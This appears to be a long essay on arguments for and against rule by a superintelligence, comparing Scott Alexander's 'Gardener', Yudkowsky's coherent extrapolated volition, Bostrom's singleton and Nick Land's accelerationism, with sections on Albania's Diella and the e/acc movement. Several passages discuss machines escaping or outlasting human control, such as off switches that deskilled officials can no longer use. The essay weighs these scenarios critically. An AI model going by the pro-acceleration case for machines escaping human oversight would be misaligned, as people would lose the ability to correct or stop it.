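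The remaining option is coordination. A government can require filters on the lake, but governments also compete for votes, investment and military strength. Alexander allows that an absolute monarch permanently free of rivals would escape this pressure, though he might be a tyrant like Stalin. Real monarchs have never been in that position, because they depend on generals and tax collectors who could replace them. Even a perfect monarch would rule only one country and still face competition from less scrupulous neighbours. Alexander concludes that only a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, could stand outside the competition everywhere at once and keep it within bounds.

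The fish farms show that some of these traps are real, but people escape many of them without a ruler. *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander assumes complete selfishness, and that his pessimism is unwarranted if people are only 95 per cent selfish. This holds when the sacrifice is small. A farmer who values each dollar his neighbours lose at 5 cents counts the harm he does to the other 999 as about 50 dollars a month, so he runs a filter that costs 40 dollars a month but still switches off one that costs 300.

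People also make rules for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a Swiss village, Törbel, whose inhabitants decided in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter, and enforced the rule for centuries. Countries did something similar with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Alexander could reasonably reply that substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap and that countries gained very little by cheating.

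His logic also applies to the people who would build the Gardener. A laboratory that spends an extra year checking its machine's goals may lose to one that doesn't, so the competition that makes a Gardener desirable also makes the winning machine less likely to be one. If the laboratories can agree to slow down and check, human beings have solved the hardest coordination problem without a Gardener. Alexander's side has one good answer, which is that a Gardener would let people succeed once instead of having to keep succeeding forever.

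### Land's quarrel with the gardener

Alexander discusses Land's view of Gnon, a mock deity that neoreactionary bloggers invented and named by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God." *Rationalist Gods*, a web page that collects such figures, quotes Land's definition from 2013: "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed." According to Alexander, Land wants people to obey Gnon and thinks that a society defies natural law, and will suffer for it, if it supports those who could not survive on their own or lets its culture decay. Alexander then quotes another neoreactionary, who wrote under the name Nyan Sandwich and wanted to tame Gnon instead, by building a walled garden in which people would control evolution, markets, war and the spread of ideas.

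Alexander replies that both are thinking too small. He argues that a country that subordinated its markets to human interests and banned dangerous research would fall to foreign armies, companies or diseases, and that an obedient country would at best last a little longer. He writes that he wants instead to "kill God", by which he means putting something that cares about human values in charge of these forces.

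His account is fair to what Land says about welfare in *The Dark Enlightenment*, but it makes Land sound like an old-fashioned moralist. By Land's definition nobody can disobey Gnon, because whatever happens is Gnon. If a Gardener took over and lasted, its rule would be Gnon too, so Land needs some other reason to reject one.

Land and Alexander both think that competition eliminates whatever does not help anyone win, that no government is exempt from it, and that intelligent machines will raise the stakes. But Alexander values art, friendship and love above winning and thinks a machine could be made to protect them, whereas Land sees competition as the source of everything worth having. Land thinks a single controller would end the rivalry that produces intelligence. In "Hell-Baked" he treats it as an iron law that whatever escapes selection degenerates. A machine with no rivals might decline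 without noticing, as birds on islands without predators lose the ability to fly.

A Gardener would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, which must be able to keep off rivals and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) points out that such a ruler could allow great variety. It might keep different societies going side by side or deliberately use evolutionary methods, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day.

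Contests inside a single system can produce skill. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Land could answer that DeepMind fixed the rules and decided what counted as winning. Selection outside such a system can also expose the judge's mistakes, whereas a singleton would judge every contest it held among its subjects. This is a weakness in any singleton, and even people who don't care about Land's cosmic ambitions have reason to worry about it.

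### What the machine would have to want

A Gardener, a superintelligence that governs on humanity's behalf, would need instructions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal, which was to have the machine work out what people would want under better conditions. He refused to write down a list of values for it. He argued that a list of ten commandments would leave out everything else and would give the programmers a power over the future that nobody else had.

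Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea from a single missing fact to knowledge in general, and from Fred to all of humanity. The machine would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we want to be. It would act only where those wishes agree.

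Extrapolation can go wrong in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability about what someone would want, muddle is self-contradiction, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. In the first version of the proposal, the machine needs much wider agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. It also fails safely if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

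Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused designing a starting procedure with designing a pleasant place to live. He thought the starting procedure should determine what humanity wants to run and then replace itself with that, which might be a different machine, a legislature or a constitution. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost at once, and lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

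That problem is partly mathematical. Imagine three equal groups of voters choosing between hospitals, schools and lower taxes. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers schools, then lower taxes, then hospitals, and the third prefers lower taxes, then hospitals, then schools. Two thirds of the voters prefer hospitals to schools, two thirds prefer schools to lower taxes, and two thirds prefer lower taxes to hospitals. Even a superintelligence couldn't identify the option the majority likes best, because for every option there is another that most voters prefer.

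Weighting wishes by how strongly people hold them does not remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky at first suggested that a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Suppose that ten people out of a hundred passionately want a river left wild, and sixty mildly want a dam. If a passionate wish scores 7 and a mild one 1, the wild river wins by 70 to 60. If a passionate wish scores 5, the dam wins by 60 to 50. A machine could measure how strongly everyone feels, but how much that strength should count is the kind of question people disagree about in politics.

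The best evidence for Yudkowsky's hope is that informed discussion narrows some disagreements. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024, 5,734 people in Britain discussed policy questions in small groups. A language model drafted statements meant to express each group's shared view. Participants preferred these drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were citizens of one country, discussed ordinary policies, and did not have to live under the result.

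Yudkowsky would have the machine leave options open where people's wishes conflict. It would then govern matters on which people would eventually agree, such as preventing extinction, and leave them to argue about religion, property and abortion. Humanity would benefit greatly, but much of politics would remain.

### Who writes the first instruction?

Somebody also has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To check his own fairness, he imagines members of al-Qaeda programming the machine and asks what he would advise them to do. Neither side can expect the other to accept its views on religion. The most either can ask is that the other extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, so he follows that advice himself.

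The thought experiment is a good argument against writing one's own creed into the machine. But it persuades only people who already prefer an impartial procedure to a chance of winning control, and many governments might prefer the chance. An impartial procedure also has to specify whose wishes count. Yudkowsky starts with human beings now alive and lets them decide whether to add chimpanzees. Someone who thinks animals should be included from the start would say that this prejudges the matter, since the chimpanzees have no part in deciding. Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

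He also admits that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, which he calls "a real possibility". He still declines to add a bill of rights, partly because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Giving each person a machine that follows only their own volition does not satisfy him either. He reasons that people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would last forever.

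His safeguards are an off switch before the machine takes charge and, possibly, a Last Judge, a person who looks at a forecast of the outcome and either approves or rejects it. The Judge cannot steer the outcome, because that would amount to taking over the world. The programmers may start again with a different design, but he would allow them only about three attempts, so that they do not keep trying until they get a future they like. These limits are meant to keep anyone from imposing a private vision, but the Judge would give one person a veto over the whole human future. Somebody would have to choose that person, and it is hard to imagine a more fiercely contested appointment.

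### Being right and being in charge

Even a machine with excellent goals would need some right to be obeyed. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund examines epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The case for it makes three claims: some political decisions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on the vote, some people know better than others which decisions those are, and those people ought to rule. Estlund accepts the first two but denies the third, replying to the expert who demands power, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

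His reason is that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people could object to any test of wisdom. If graduates had extra votes, for example, they might share a bias that no one had yet noticed. The objection would apply even to a superintelligence that had predicted recessions and cured diseases for thirty years. That record would show that it was good at reaching goals, but not that it was weighing freedom against safety correctly, because there is no independent measure of the correct balance.

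The legal philosopher John Danaher applied this debate to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms collect and process the information behind decisions, and so shape or limit what people can do. He thinks a procedure is legitimate only if people can understand it and take part in it, and he worries that algorithms will become harder to follow as they become more accurate. He doubts that the remedies he considers are enough. An official who reviews a decision without being able to follow it is only approving it as a formality, and allowing only simple algorithms gives up some of the accuracy that was the reason for using algorithms.

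Defenders of machine rule can draw on Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better than they would without it. A pilot, for example, lands more safely by obeying air traffic control than by trusting his own eyes. By this standard, a well-aligned superintelligence would have a better claim to obedience than any government in history. It might also explain its decisions more clearly than ministers do, which would ease Danaher's worry.

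Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would include marriage, even if a program could choose a better spouse for them. The main question is whether the exception also covers making the laws one lives under. Someone who values self-government only for its results has little reason to keep it once a machine gets better results. But no improvement in the machine can answer the objection that laws made without people's consent insult them as adults, however good the laws are.

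People could consent to being governed by a superintelligence. Voters already accept central banks that set interest rates without asking them, and a parliament might give a superintelligence far more power. But a parliament sets the bank's target and can change it. If a superintelligence held its powers on the same terms, people would still have to set its goals, review them and decide whether to renew its mandate. Those are political decisions, so even the most legitimate form of machine government would not end politics.

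Yudkowsky would accept some of this. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no duty to agree with it. He describes the machine's work as emergency first aid, and expects people to take over by direct vote once they know enough to make choices they would not later regret. If it went as he hoped, politics would be suspended while humanity grew up, but the machine would judge when humanity had grown up.

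### A ruler nobody can replace

Human governments make mistakes, and much of democracy consists of ways to detect those mistakes and remove the government responsible. Bostrom adds that competition and contact between countries also correct bad governments. A state with a ruinous economic system falls behind its neighbours, its people leave, foreign ideas and inventions reach it, and reformers can cite more successful societies as examples. A bad singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, would face none of these pressures. Under a singleton, he writes, "all the eggs are in one basket," and surveillance could make its rule permanent.

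Small risks add up under a permanent ruler. If a singleton had a 1 per cent chance of going irreversibly wrong in each decade, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. An elected government goes wrong far more often, but voters usually replace it within an election or two.

Bostrom would reply that a divided world also runs permanent risks. He thinks some problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist, including arms races in new weapons and a future scramble for space in which colonists burn up the resources they are racing for. If the chance of a war that ends civilisation were also 1 per cent a decade, the divided world would face the same 63 per cent risk over a thousand years. Nobody knows the true chance in either case. His definition of a singleton also includes a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone enforces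 on everyone else. People who accept his case for coordination can therefore want a world government with elections, which would be slower than a superintelligence and easier to remove.

An off switch would help if people kept both the power and the ability to use it. After two generations of machine government, officials throughout the state might have lost the skills to run it themselves, like tax staff who no longer know how to audit by hand. People can lose influence in this way without any takeover. Officials would then be unable to switch the machine off without causing a famine. A constitution could require people to keep doing some of the work, as airlines make pilots practise landing by hand, but the requirement would have to stay in force for many years while the machine did everything better.

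### Albania's artificial minister

Albania has already given an AI system a seat in its cabinet, at least in name. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would be his new minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders completely free of corruption, which is a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union.

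Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft. According to official figures, it had helped issue 36,600 documents by the time of its promotion. It appears as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of an Albanian actress. A week after the announcement, Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar said it would help people, not replace them, while opposition members protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

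Very little had changed in law, since the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Rama said that it would take over decisions on tenders step by step, but Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation of the program. In December 2025 a court placed the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

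Procurement is a sensible place to try such a system because nearly everybody agrees on the aim, a good road at a fair price. But a corrupt official can write the specification so that only one company qualifies, and a program that scores the bids accurately will then choose that company. Diella is evidence about what politicians will promise on behalf of AI, but it doesn't test whether a machine can govern, because a prime minister appointed it and answers for it.

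### What people tell pollsters

Many people like the idea in principle. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Fifty-one per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of the British were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents approved and 60 per cent of Americans did not.

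With only about 250 respondents per country, the national figures could easily be off by six points. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because it offers a chance to get rid of some politicians, which is popular everywhere, and leaves out who would program the AI replacing them. An AI with some of the seats also wouldn't be governing, since the elected members could outvote it.

Surveys find less support for AI in government when their questions are more specific. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, a majority said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 people in Germany each read about one of three ways to settle the European Union's budget: politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or the system made proposals and politicians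 chose. Respondents rated the system deciding alone as the least legitimate. They rated the procedures and results of the mixed arrangement about as highly as those of the present one, in which politicians decide alone, but felt that the present one gave citizens the most say.

Britons have had one chance to vote for something like this, at the July 2024 general election, when the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. He promised that an AI system would talk to his constituents day and night, and that he would vote in parliament as they directed through it.

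## If nobody steers the process, why argue for speeding it up?

People who hope for a benevolent machine ruler have something to campaign for, since somebody must build it and decide what goals to give it. It is harder to see what Land is campaigning for. If machine intelligence will escape human control whatever anyone does, an essay urging people to hurry is wasted effort. If the essay makes a difference, the outcome depends partly on what people decide, and they could decide against speeding up.

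Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism opens with this dilemma. He advises readers to work out quickly what they think, because anyone who fumbles the question will "lose, perhaps very badly". He also says that one of accelerationism's predictions is that readers will be too slow to deal with it coherently. Readers who believed the prediction would have little reason to take the advice.

Greek philosophers called this problem the idle argument. If fate has settled whether a sick man will recover or die, he has no reason to call a doctor. In the 1890s the German jurist Rudolf Stammler used a version of this argument against Marxists. He observed that nobody founds a party to bring about a lunar eclipse, and asked why anyone would found one to bring about a revolution that is bound to come.

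Land could reply that machine rule is certain to come and that advocacy makes it come sooner. This removes the contradiction and fits his complaint that democracy slows techno-capital down. But people can usually also delay what they can hurry. If they can put machine rule off by fifty years, and then by another fifty, it may never come, so Land would also have to show that they can't keep delaying it forever.

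### Willing the end of the will

Goldsmiths, University of London, held the first public event about accelerationism in September 2010. Brassier, who was then editing Land's collected essays with Mackay, asked in his talk whether the programme makes sense on its own terms. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a blogger's notes for a reading group, reconstructs the argument.

Land treats capitalism as Kant treated things in themselves, as something people cannot know, but he also thinks it produces our thoughts. On this view, our understanding of the world and of our own actions is a by-product of capitalism. Xenogothic compares us to a car whose accelerator is being pressed by something else. If so, nobody can accelerate anything.

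On this reading, Land answers that people can still help the process along or obstruct it. Brassier asks in response, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?", because helping the process along is a decision, and Land's theory treats such decisions as by-products of the process.

Land can consistently want a future in which human beings decide nothing, just as a patient can choose a general anaesthetic that will leave her unable to choose anything for two hours. There is no contradiction, because she decides before she loses consciousness. Brassier's question is a stronger objection to the claim that human decisions are already ineffective. Anyone who believes this and still recommends cooperating with the process is asking people to make a choice while holding that their choices have no effect.

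Brassier also had the practical worry that Land offered tactics without a strategy, and that people who intensify whatever is happening, with no goal of their own, can end up working for somebody who has one. A reader restates this in a comment below Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). The worry looks perceptive in hindsight, because eighteen months after the talk Land began publishing *The Dark Enlightenment*, and his plan for the state came from Yarvin.

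Brassier's own philosophy avoids the dilemma. Lê explains that Brassier kept Land's idea that extinction exposes human self-importance, but took his example from cosmology. The solar system will end whatever anyone writes, so Brassier doesn't need to argue for its end. Lê objects that giving up politics for science leaves science in the service of capital. The objection seems fair, since research needs funding, but it supports a return to politics rather than Land's position.

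### Letting go

In 2017, the writers Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger accepted much of the dilemma and gave up trying to direct the process, a position that became known as unconditional accelerationism. Critics on the left complained that it lacked praxis, the Marxist word for political action guided by theory. Berger replied in the Synthetic Zero essay that the lack was deliberate, at least for collective action.

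Berger starts from Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities that sell for more money, which then buys more commodities. He thinks this positive feedback spreads from trade into technology, culture and government until society is too complicated for anyone to manage. Because a government can steer only what it can observe and classify, he expects every collective plan to fail, whether it comes from the left or the right, including decentralised planning.

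His most precise evidence comes from Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist who built machines called homeostats. Each one changed its settings until it reached a stable state, while its neighbours' changes kept upsetting it. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each, which have 390,625 possible combinations, could settle in a couple of seconds. Ashby calculated that a hundred, each connected to all the others, would need far longer than the age of the universe, because they have about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations.

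The calculation assumes that every machine disturbs every other and that all of them have to settle together. If each could find its setting and keep it, a hundred machines would need at most 2,500 tries in total. Ashby concluded that a large brain must consist of loosely connected parts. Much of government works this way too, since a city can change its bus routes without changing its water supply. AI may affect everything else more than buses do, but Berger would have to show that the effect is too great for any law to work.

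Having ruled out collective action, the essay ends by favouring individual action through exit and agorism, which means building markets outside the reach of the state, as good ways of furthering the process. This brings the dilemma back, because if the forces Berger describes will dissolve states anyway, people don't need to help them by trading in secret. The commenter who restated Brassier also asked why anyone should care about acceleration unless it served some human interest, and the essay doesn't answer this question.

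Garton was more consistent. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* quotes a passage from his old blog in which he calls his position "antipraxis". He denies that this means doing nothing, because that would still be an answer to the question of what is to be done, and a dull one. He says a person faced with processes as large as capital accumulation can only answer, "Do what thou wilt", and "Let go." Land at one stage did advise doing nothing, under the name "horrorism", and Xenogothic complains that people confuse this with antipraxis.

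Xenogothic gives antipraxis a milder meaning, as action outside the institutions that usually define what counts as political, taken with a longer timescale in mind than the next election. Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of “Unconditional Acceleration”* (2018) reads the slogan "accelerate the process" as a call to enter a movement that nobody controls. On this account, earlier readers had credited the "we" in the slogan with far too much power.

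Garton escapes the dilemma because he has stopped advocating anything, so he can no longer object to anything either. A person who does as she wills may decide to spend her life regulating AI. An unconditional accelerationist can predict that she will fail, but he cannot tell her that she is wrong to try, or tell her colleague in a laboratory to work faster.

### Predictions that help to come true

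Hyperstition is the idea that a prediction can help make itself true. If it can, Land's essays would have a purpose even if nobody steers the process, because writing about techno-capital would help it grow, as an engineer's work does.

Bitcoin shows how this can happen. When the network started in January 2009, a coin had no price and no shop accepted it. Nakamoto, its inventor, suggested that month that people might get some in case it caught on, and added, "If enough people think the same way, that becomes a self fulfilling prophecy." Some did, and the price began to rise. Higher prices attracted miners, who made the record of payments harder to attack, and exchanges, which made the coins easier to sell. Each improvement gave later buyers more reason to think Bitcoin would catch on. In December 2024 the price of a coin passed 100,000 dollars, though no company's profits or government's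 taxes backed it.

How much belief can raise a price depends on how strongly the price responds to it. Suppose that a coin's price each month is 10 dollars, its worth to people who use it for payments, plus half of whatever price its holders expected. If a prophet persuades everyone to expect 100 dollars, the price reaches 60. If holders then expect each month's price to match the last, it falls to 40, then 30, then 25. It approaches 20, the only price that comes true when everyone expects it. If each dollar of expectation added more than a dollar to the price, the price would keep climbing until the buyers ran out of money. Bitcoin lost more than three quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022, although many of its holders kept predicting a rise.

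A prediction can fulfil itself only if the outcome depends on what people do and believing the prediction gives them a reason to do it. Even then, it may not come true. Theranos, an American company, raised more than 700 million dollars by promising to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors who believed the promise funded laboratories and staff, but their belief could not make the tests accurate.

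Some predictions lead people to prevent what they predict. If engineers forecast that a bridge will collapse, the authorities close it and repair it. In "Meltdown", Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". An investor may buy shares in a chipmaker because of this, but most people who believed it would want somebody to stop the machines. Spreading the forecast therefore wins support both for speeding up the process and for stopping it.

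O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* describes a related practice in art, myth-science, which creates alternative fictions that call forth a different kind of person. Such fictions can succeed without being accurate. Land wants his to be accurate about the future of the planet, but hyperstition makes him a less reliable source. Someone who hopes to make a forecast true by repeating it will repeat it whatever the evidence, so readers have reason to discount it, as they would a claim from anyone with a stake in being believed.

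Appealing to hyperstition also means giving up the claim of inevitability. If the future depends on people believing in it, they can refuse to believe or spread a rival story. Competing to persuade the public about the future is a large part of what politicians do.

### Inevitable through what people do

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered the idle argument in the third century BC. He said that fate settles causes along with results, so if a sick man is going to recover, calling the doctor may be how it happens. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave Stammler much the same answer in 1898, arguing that human action is one of the causes of a revolution, though it plays no part in an eclipse.

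Land can argue without contradiction that techno-capital is certain to advance and that it advances through people's choices. Parisians, for example, are certain to buy bread tomorrow, and they will do so by choice. His argument needs no hidden force, only companies and governments that each keep building because their rivals will build if they don't.

But this certainty does not give any particular Parisian a reason to buy bread unless she wants some. Suppose that 10,000 researchers of equal ability will complete a superintelligence in ten years. If one of them resigns and nobody replaces her, the others will finish about nine hours late. That delay gives her a small reason to stay if she looks forward to the machine, or to leave if she fears it. The inevitability of the result doesn't favour either choice.

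Someone might still argue for acceleration in order to be on the winning side. That would make sense if the winner rewarded its allies, but in Land's theory techno-capital discards people once it no longer needs them.

Land has tried to give a reason, which Negarestani quotes in his December 2025 polemic in Triple Ampersand. If everything we want leads through Pythia, Land argues, then "what we really want is Pythia". He draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described production as increasingly roundabout. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week and far more afterwards, and an industrial economy takes much longer detours for the same reason. Land treats the longest detour as the real purpose. Negarestani objects that needing a means does not turn it into the end. The fisherman makes the net because he wants fish, and he would go back to using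 his hands if he learned that the finished net would kill him. The same objection can be made to Lê's similar argument about intelligence.

Land also points out that people keep buying the products that feed the process, which he takes as proof of what they prefer. Negarestani objects that their choices show only what they picked from the options the system gave them. If a commuter in a town without buses buys a car, the purchase doesn't show whether she would have preferred a bus.

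### Can intelligence do without reasons?

Negarestani's main objection, which he first set out in "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014), concerns what intelligence is. He argued that being human is less a biological fact than a commitment with consequences. Someone who says that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals is committed to whales breathing air, even if he hasn't noticed. If he then found a whale that didn't, he would have to give up one of the two claims. People who follow their commitments through may have to abandon much of what they believe about themselves. Negarestani calls this power of revision the inhuman, and he locates it inside human beings.

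Land describes a force that comes from outside people and dissolves them. *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (Triple Ampersand, 2020) contrasts his position with Negarestani's through Land's book on Bataille, in which Land prefers rotting flesh to the skeleton, the part of a corpse that people find easiest to admire. Negarestani wants something closer to a skeleton, a framework that stays in place while people rebuild what it supports. According to the essay, Land attacks every fixed structure without a programme for what comes next, and this tends to let a despotic order return.

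Negarestani holds that intelligence consists in giving reasons, answering objections and correcting mistakes. Courts, laboratories and parliaments are among the means of doing this, however badly they sometimes work. Land counts these practices as part of the human security system and expects intelligence to grow faster without them. Negarestani thinks it could not grow at all without them, because a process that never has to answer objections cannot distinguish an improvement from any other change.

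Land relies on the market to make that distinction. Negarestani replies in the 2025 polemic, "Price is a signal, not a reason." When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and buyers adjust without hearing about the weather, which is useful. But the price also reflects who owns the land and who has no choice but to sell, and nobody can tell from the price whether those arrangements are any good.

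He adds that a trait can survive without being what the process selects for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both traits persisted because animals with hearts survived, but only the pumping helped them survive. Similarly, a company may outlast its rivals because of intelligence, a patent or political connections. Land's argument depends on markets selecting for intelligence, and we can't establish that just by looking at which companies survived.

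Rules can also help a system to run at all, which Land leaves out when he pictures politics as a brake. Negarestani cites a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they all wait forever for a second fork. If one of them agrees to start with the fork on the right, somebody can always eat.

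Land's defenders reply that this account mistakes human conversation for intelligence. Lê, who returned to Land in *Unknown Lands* (2025), made this case against Negarestani in a 2019 article, "Spirit in the Crypt". As Triple Ampersand reports it, Lê regards the demand for shared language and norms as dogmatic humanism, and expects superior intelligences to dispel human illusions by demonstration, more effectively than argument could. On this view, "only time will tell" who was right. Lê was more critical of Land the year before that article, complaining that Land's neoreactionary politics was narcissistic and depended on gratifying people's greed, which is a human motive in a process that is supposed to have nothing human about it.

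Lê's reply has some force, since AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world without defending any of its moves. But the people who judged it the best used rules they could state and check. Negarestani points out that "only time will tell" is itself a reason, offered by someone who claims that reasons no longer count. Even after one side has won, it would take an argument to decide whether that side was more intelligent or only better armed.

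Negarestani's objection is limited too. A machine that planned and fought better than people could take over without justifying itself to anyone. He would refuse to call it intelligent, but that would not protect the people it displaced. His argument therefore weakens Land's admiration for the machine more than the forecast that it will arrive. He would grant the standing of a person, including protection from slavery, to any machine that could bind itself by reasons, so his argument does not rest on loyalty to our species.

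### The pleasure of giving in

Benjamin Noys thinks instead that enjoyment leads people to argue for something they believe nobody can stop. Johnson (2013), in *Dark Trajectories*, summarises an early version of Noys's criticism, which is that Land treats the logic of deregulated markets as a law of nature, and that the would-be rebel who speeds it up ends up serving capitalism.

Noys argues in *Malign Velocities* that accelerationists find a thrill in being cogs in a machine. If submission counts as a forbidden pleasure, giving in to capitalism can feel daring. The clearest precedent is Jean-François Lyotard, a French philosopher whose *Libidinal Economy* (1974) outraged the left by claiming that English workers in the industrial revolution had enjoyed their exhaustion in the mines and foundries.

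Noys's diagnosis doesn't refute Land's forecast, since an exciting theory may still be true, but it does count against the recommendation to speed the process up. Acceleration more easily excites someone reading about it than a warehouse worker whose scanner times every trip to the shelves. She has lived with acceleration for years without being asked whether she wanted it.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, an e-flux preface to the new edition of his book, Noys (2025) finds that left-wing accelerationism has mostly faded into more sober work, while the right-wing version survives in effective accelerationism and, in the other sense of the word, among violent extremists. He credits accelerationists with challenging the left's fear of technology, but thinks they replaced that fear with love without examining either. He also admits that his own earlier criticism relied too heavily on will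 and choice, a habit he traces to Nietzsche.

Noys compares the movement with the Italian Futurists, who worshipped speed and turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". He argues that this leaves out the question of who controls the machines, which Marxists used to ask about the means of production. Land would answer that even the owners don't control them, since any owner who slows down loses to competitors. But the owner of a data centre has a lease, a loan and a planning permit, and whoever granted each one could have attached conditions.

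## What did Silicon Valley's AI accelerationists take from Land?

Some people who fund data centres now call themselves accelerationists. They talk about techno-capital, and a few mention Land, but most expect AI to make people rich. They could have got that expectation from plenty of other writers, so judging Land's influence on them depends partly on knowing what else they had read.

### A newsletter with four pseudonyms

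In May 2022, four Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter with the earliest known reference to effective accelerationism (e/acc). The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists want AI companies to slow down. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, recounts that Beff Jezos announced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

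Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, says Beff Jezos wanted a counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology. Jezos gained a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles. Émile Torres reports in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, the press described a fight between altruists and accelerationists. A few weeks later the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration".

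In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and supported the match. By then Verdon had founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of AI chip, so he stood to profit from the growth he recommended.

### The argument from heat

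In July 2022 the founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which bases the movement on physics. It starts from the work of Jeremy England, an American physicist who studies how lifeless matter might begin to behave like living matter.

A film of a glass shattering looks absurd when someone plays it backwards. When the glass breaks, energy spreads out as heat and sound, and physicists measure this spreading as entropy. For a given sequence of microscopic steps that produces an amount of entropy S, in suitable units,

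P(forward) / P(backward) = eˢ.

If S is 7, the sequence is about 1,100 times as likely as its exact reverse. England argued that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, will sometimes change into an arrangement that absorbs and scatters a lot of it, and will then seldom change back. Over time, matter may collect in such arrangements, which he called dissipative adaptation. Things that copy themselves use especially large amounts of energy, because each copy uses energy too.

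The *Notes* extends the idea from life to intelligence, then to companies and capitalism, and treats each as a better way of finding and using energy. It concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy that can do work.

This goes well beyond the formula, which compares a process with its own reverse and doesn't rank different futures. A boulder behind a low ridge would release a lot of energy by rolling into the valley, but it may sit there for a million years because nothing pushes it over. England's own equations include how easily matter can reach a state as well as how much heat it gives off on the way. They also set a minimum for that heat, and in a 2013 paper he estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum. The bacterium is therefore fairly efficient, which makes it not an obvious model for a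 civilisation trying to use as much energy as it can.

Verdon measures success on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations whose radio signals we might detect. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as reaches its planet, Type II as much as its star emits, and Type III as much as its galaxy emits. Carl Sagan added intermediate values with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, which gives about 0.73. Sagan's Type I requires 500 times as much, which we would reach in a little over 310 years if our power use grew 2 per cent a year.

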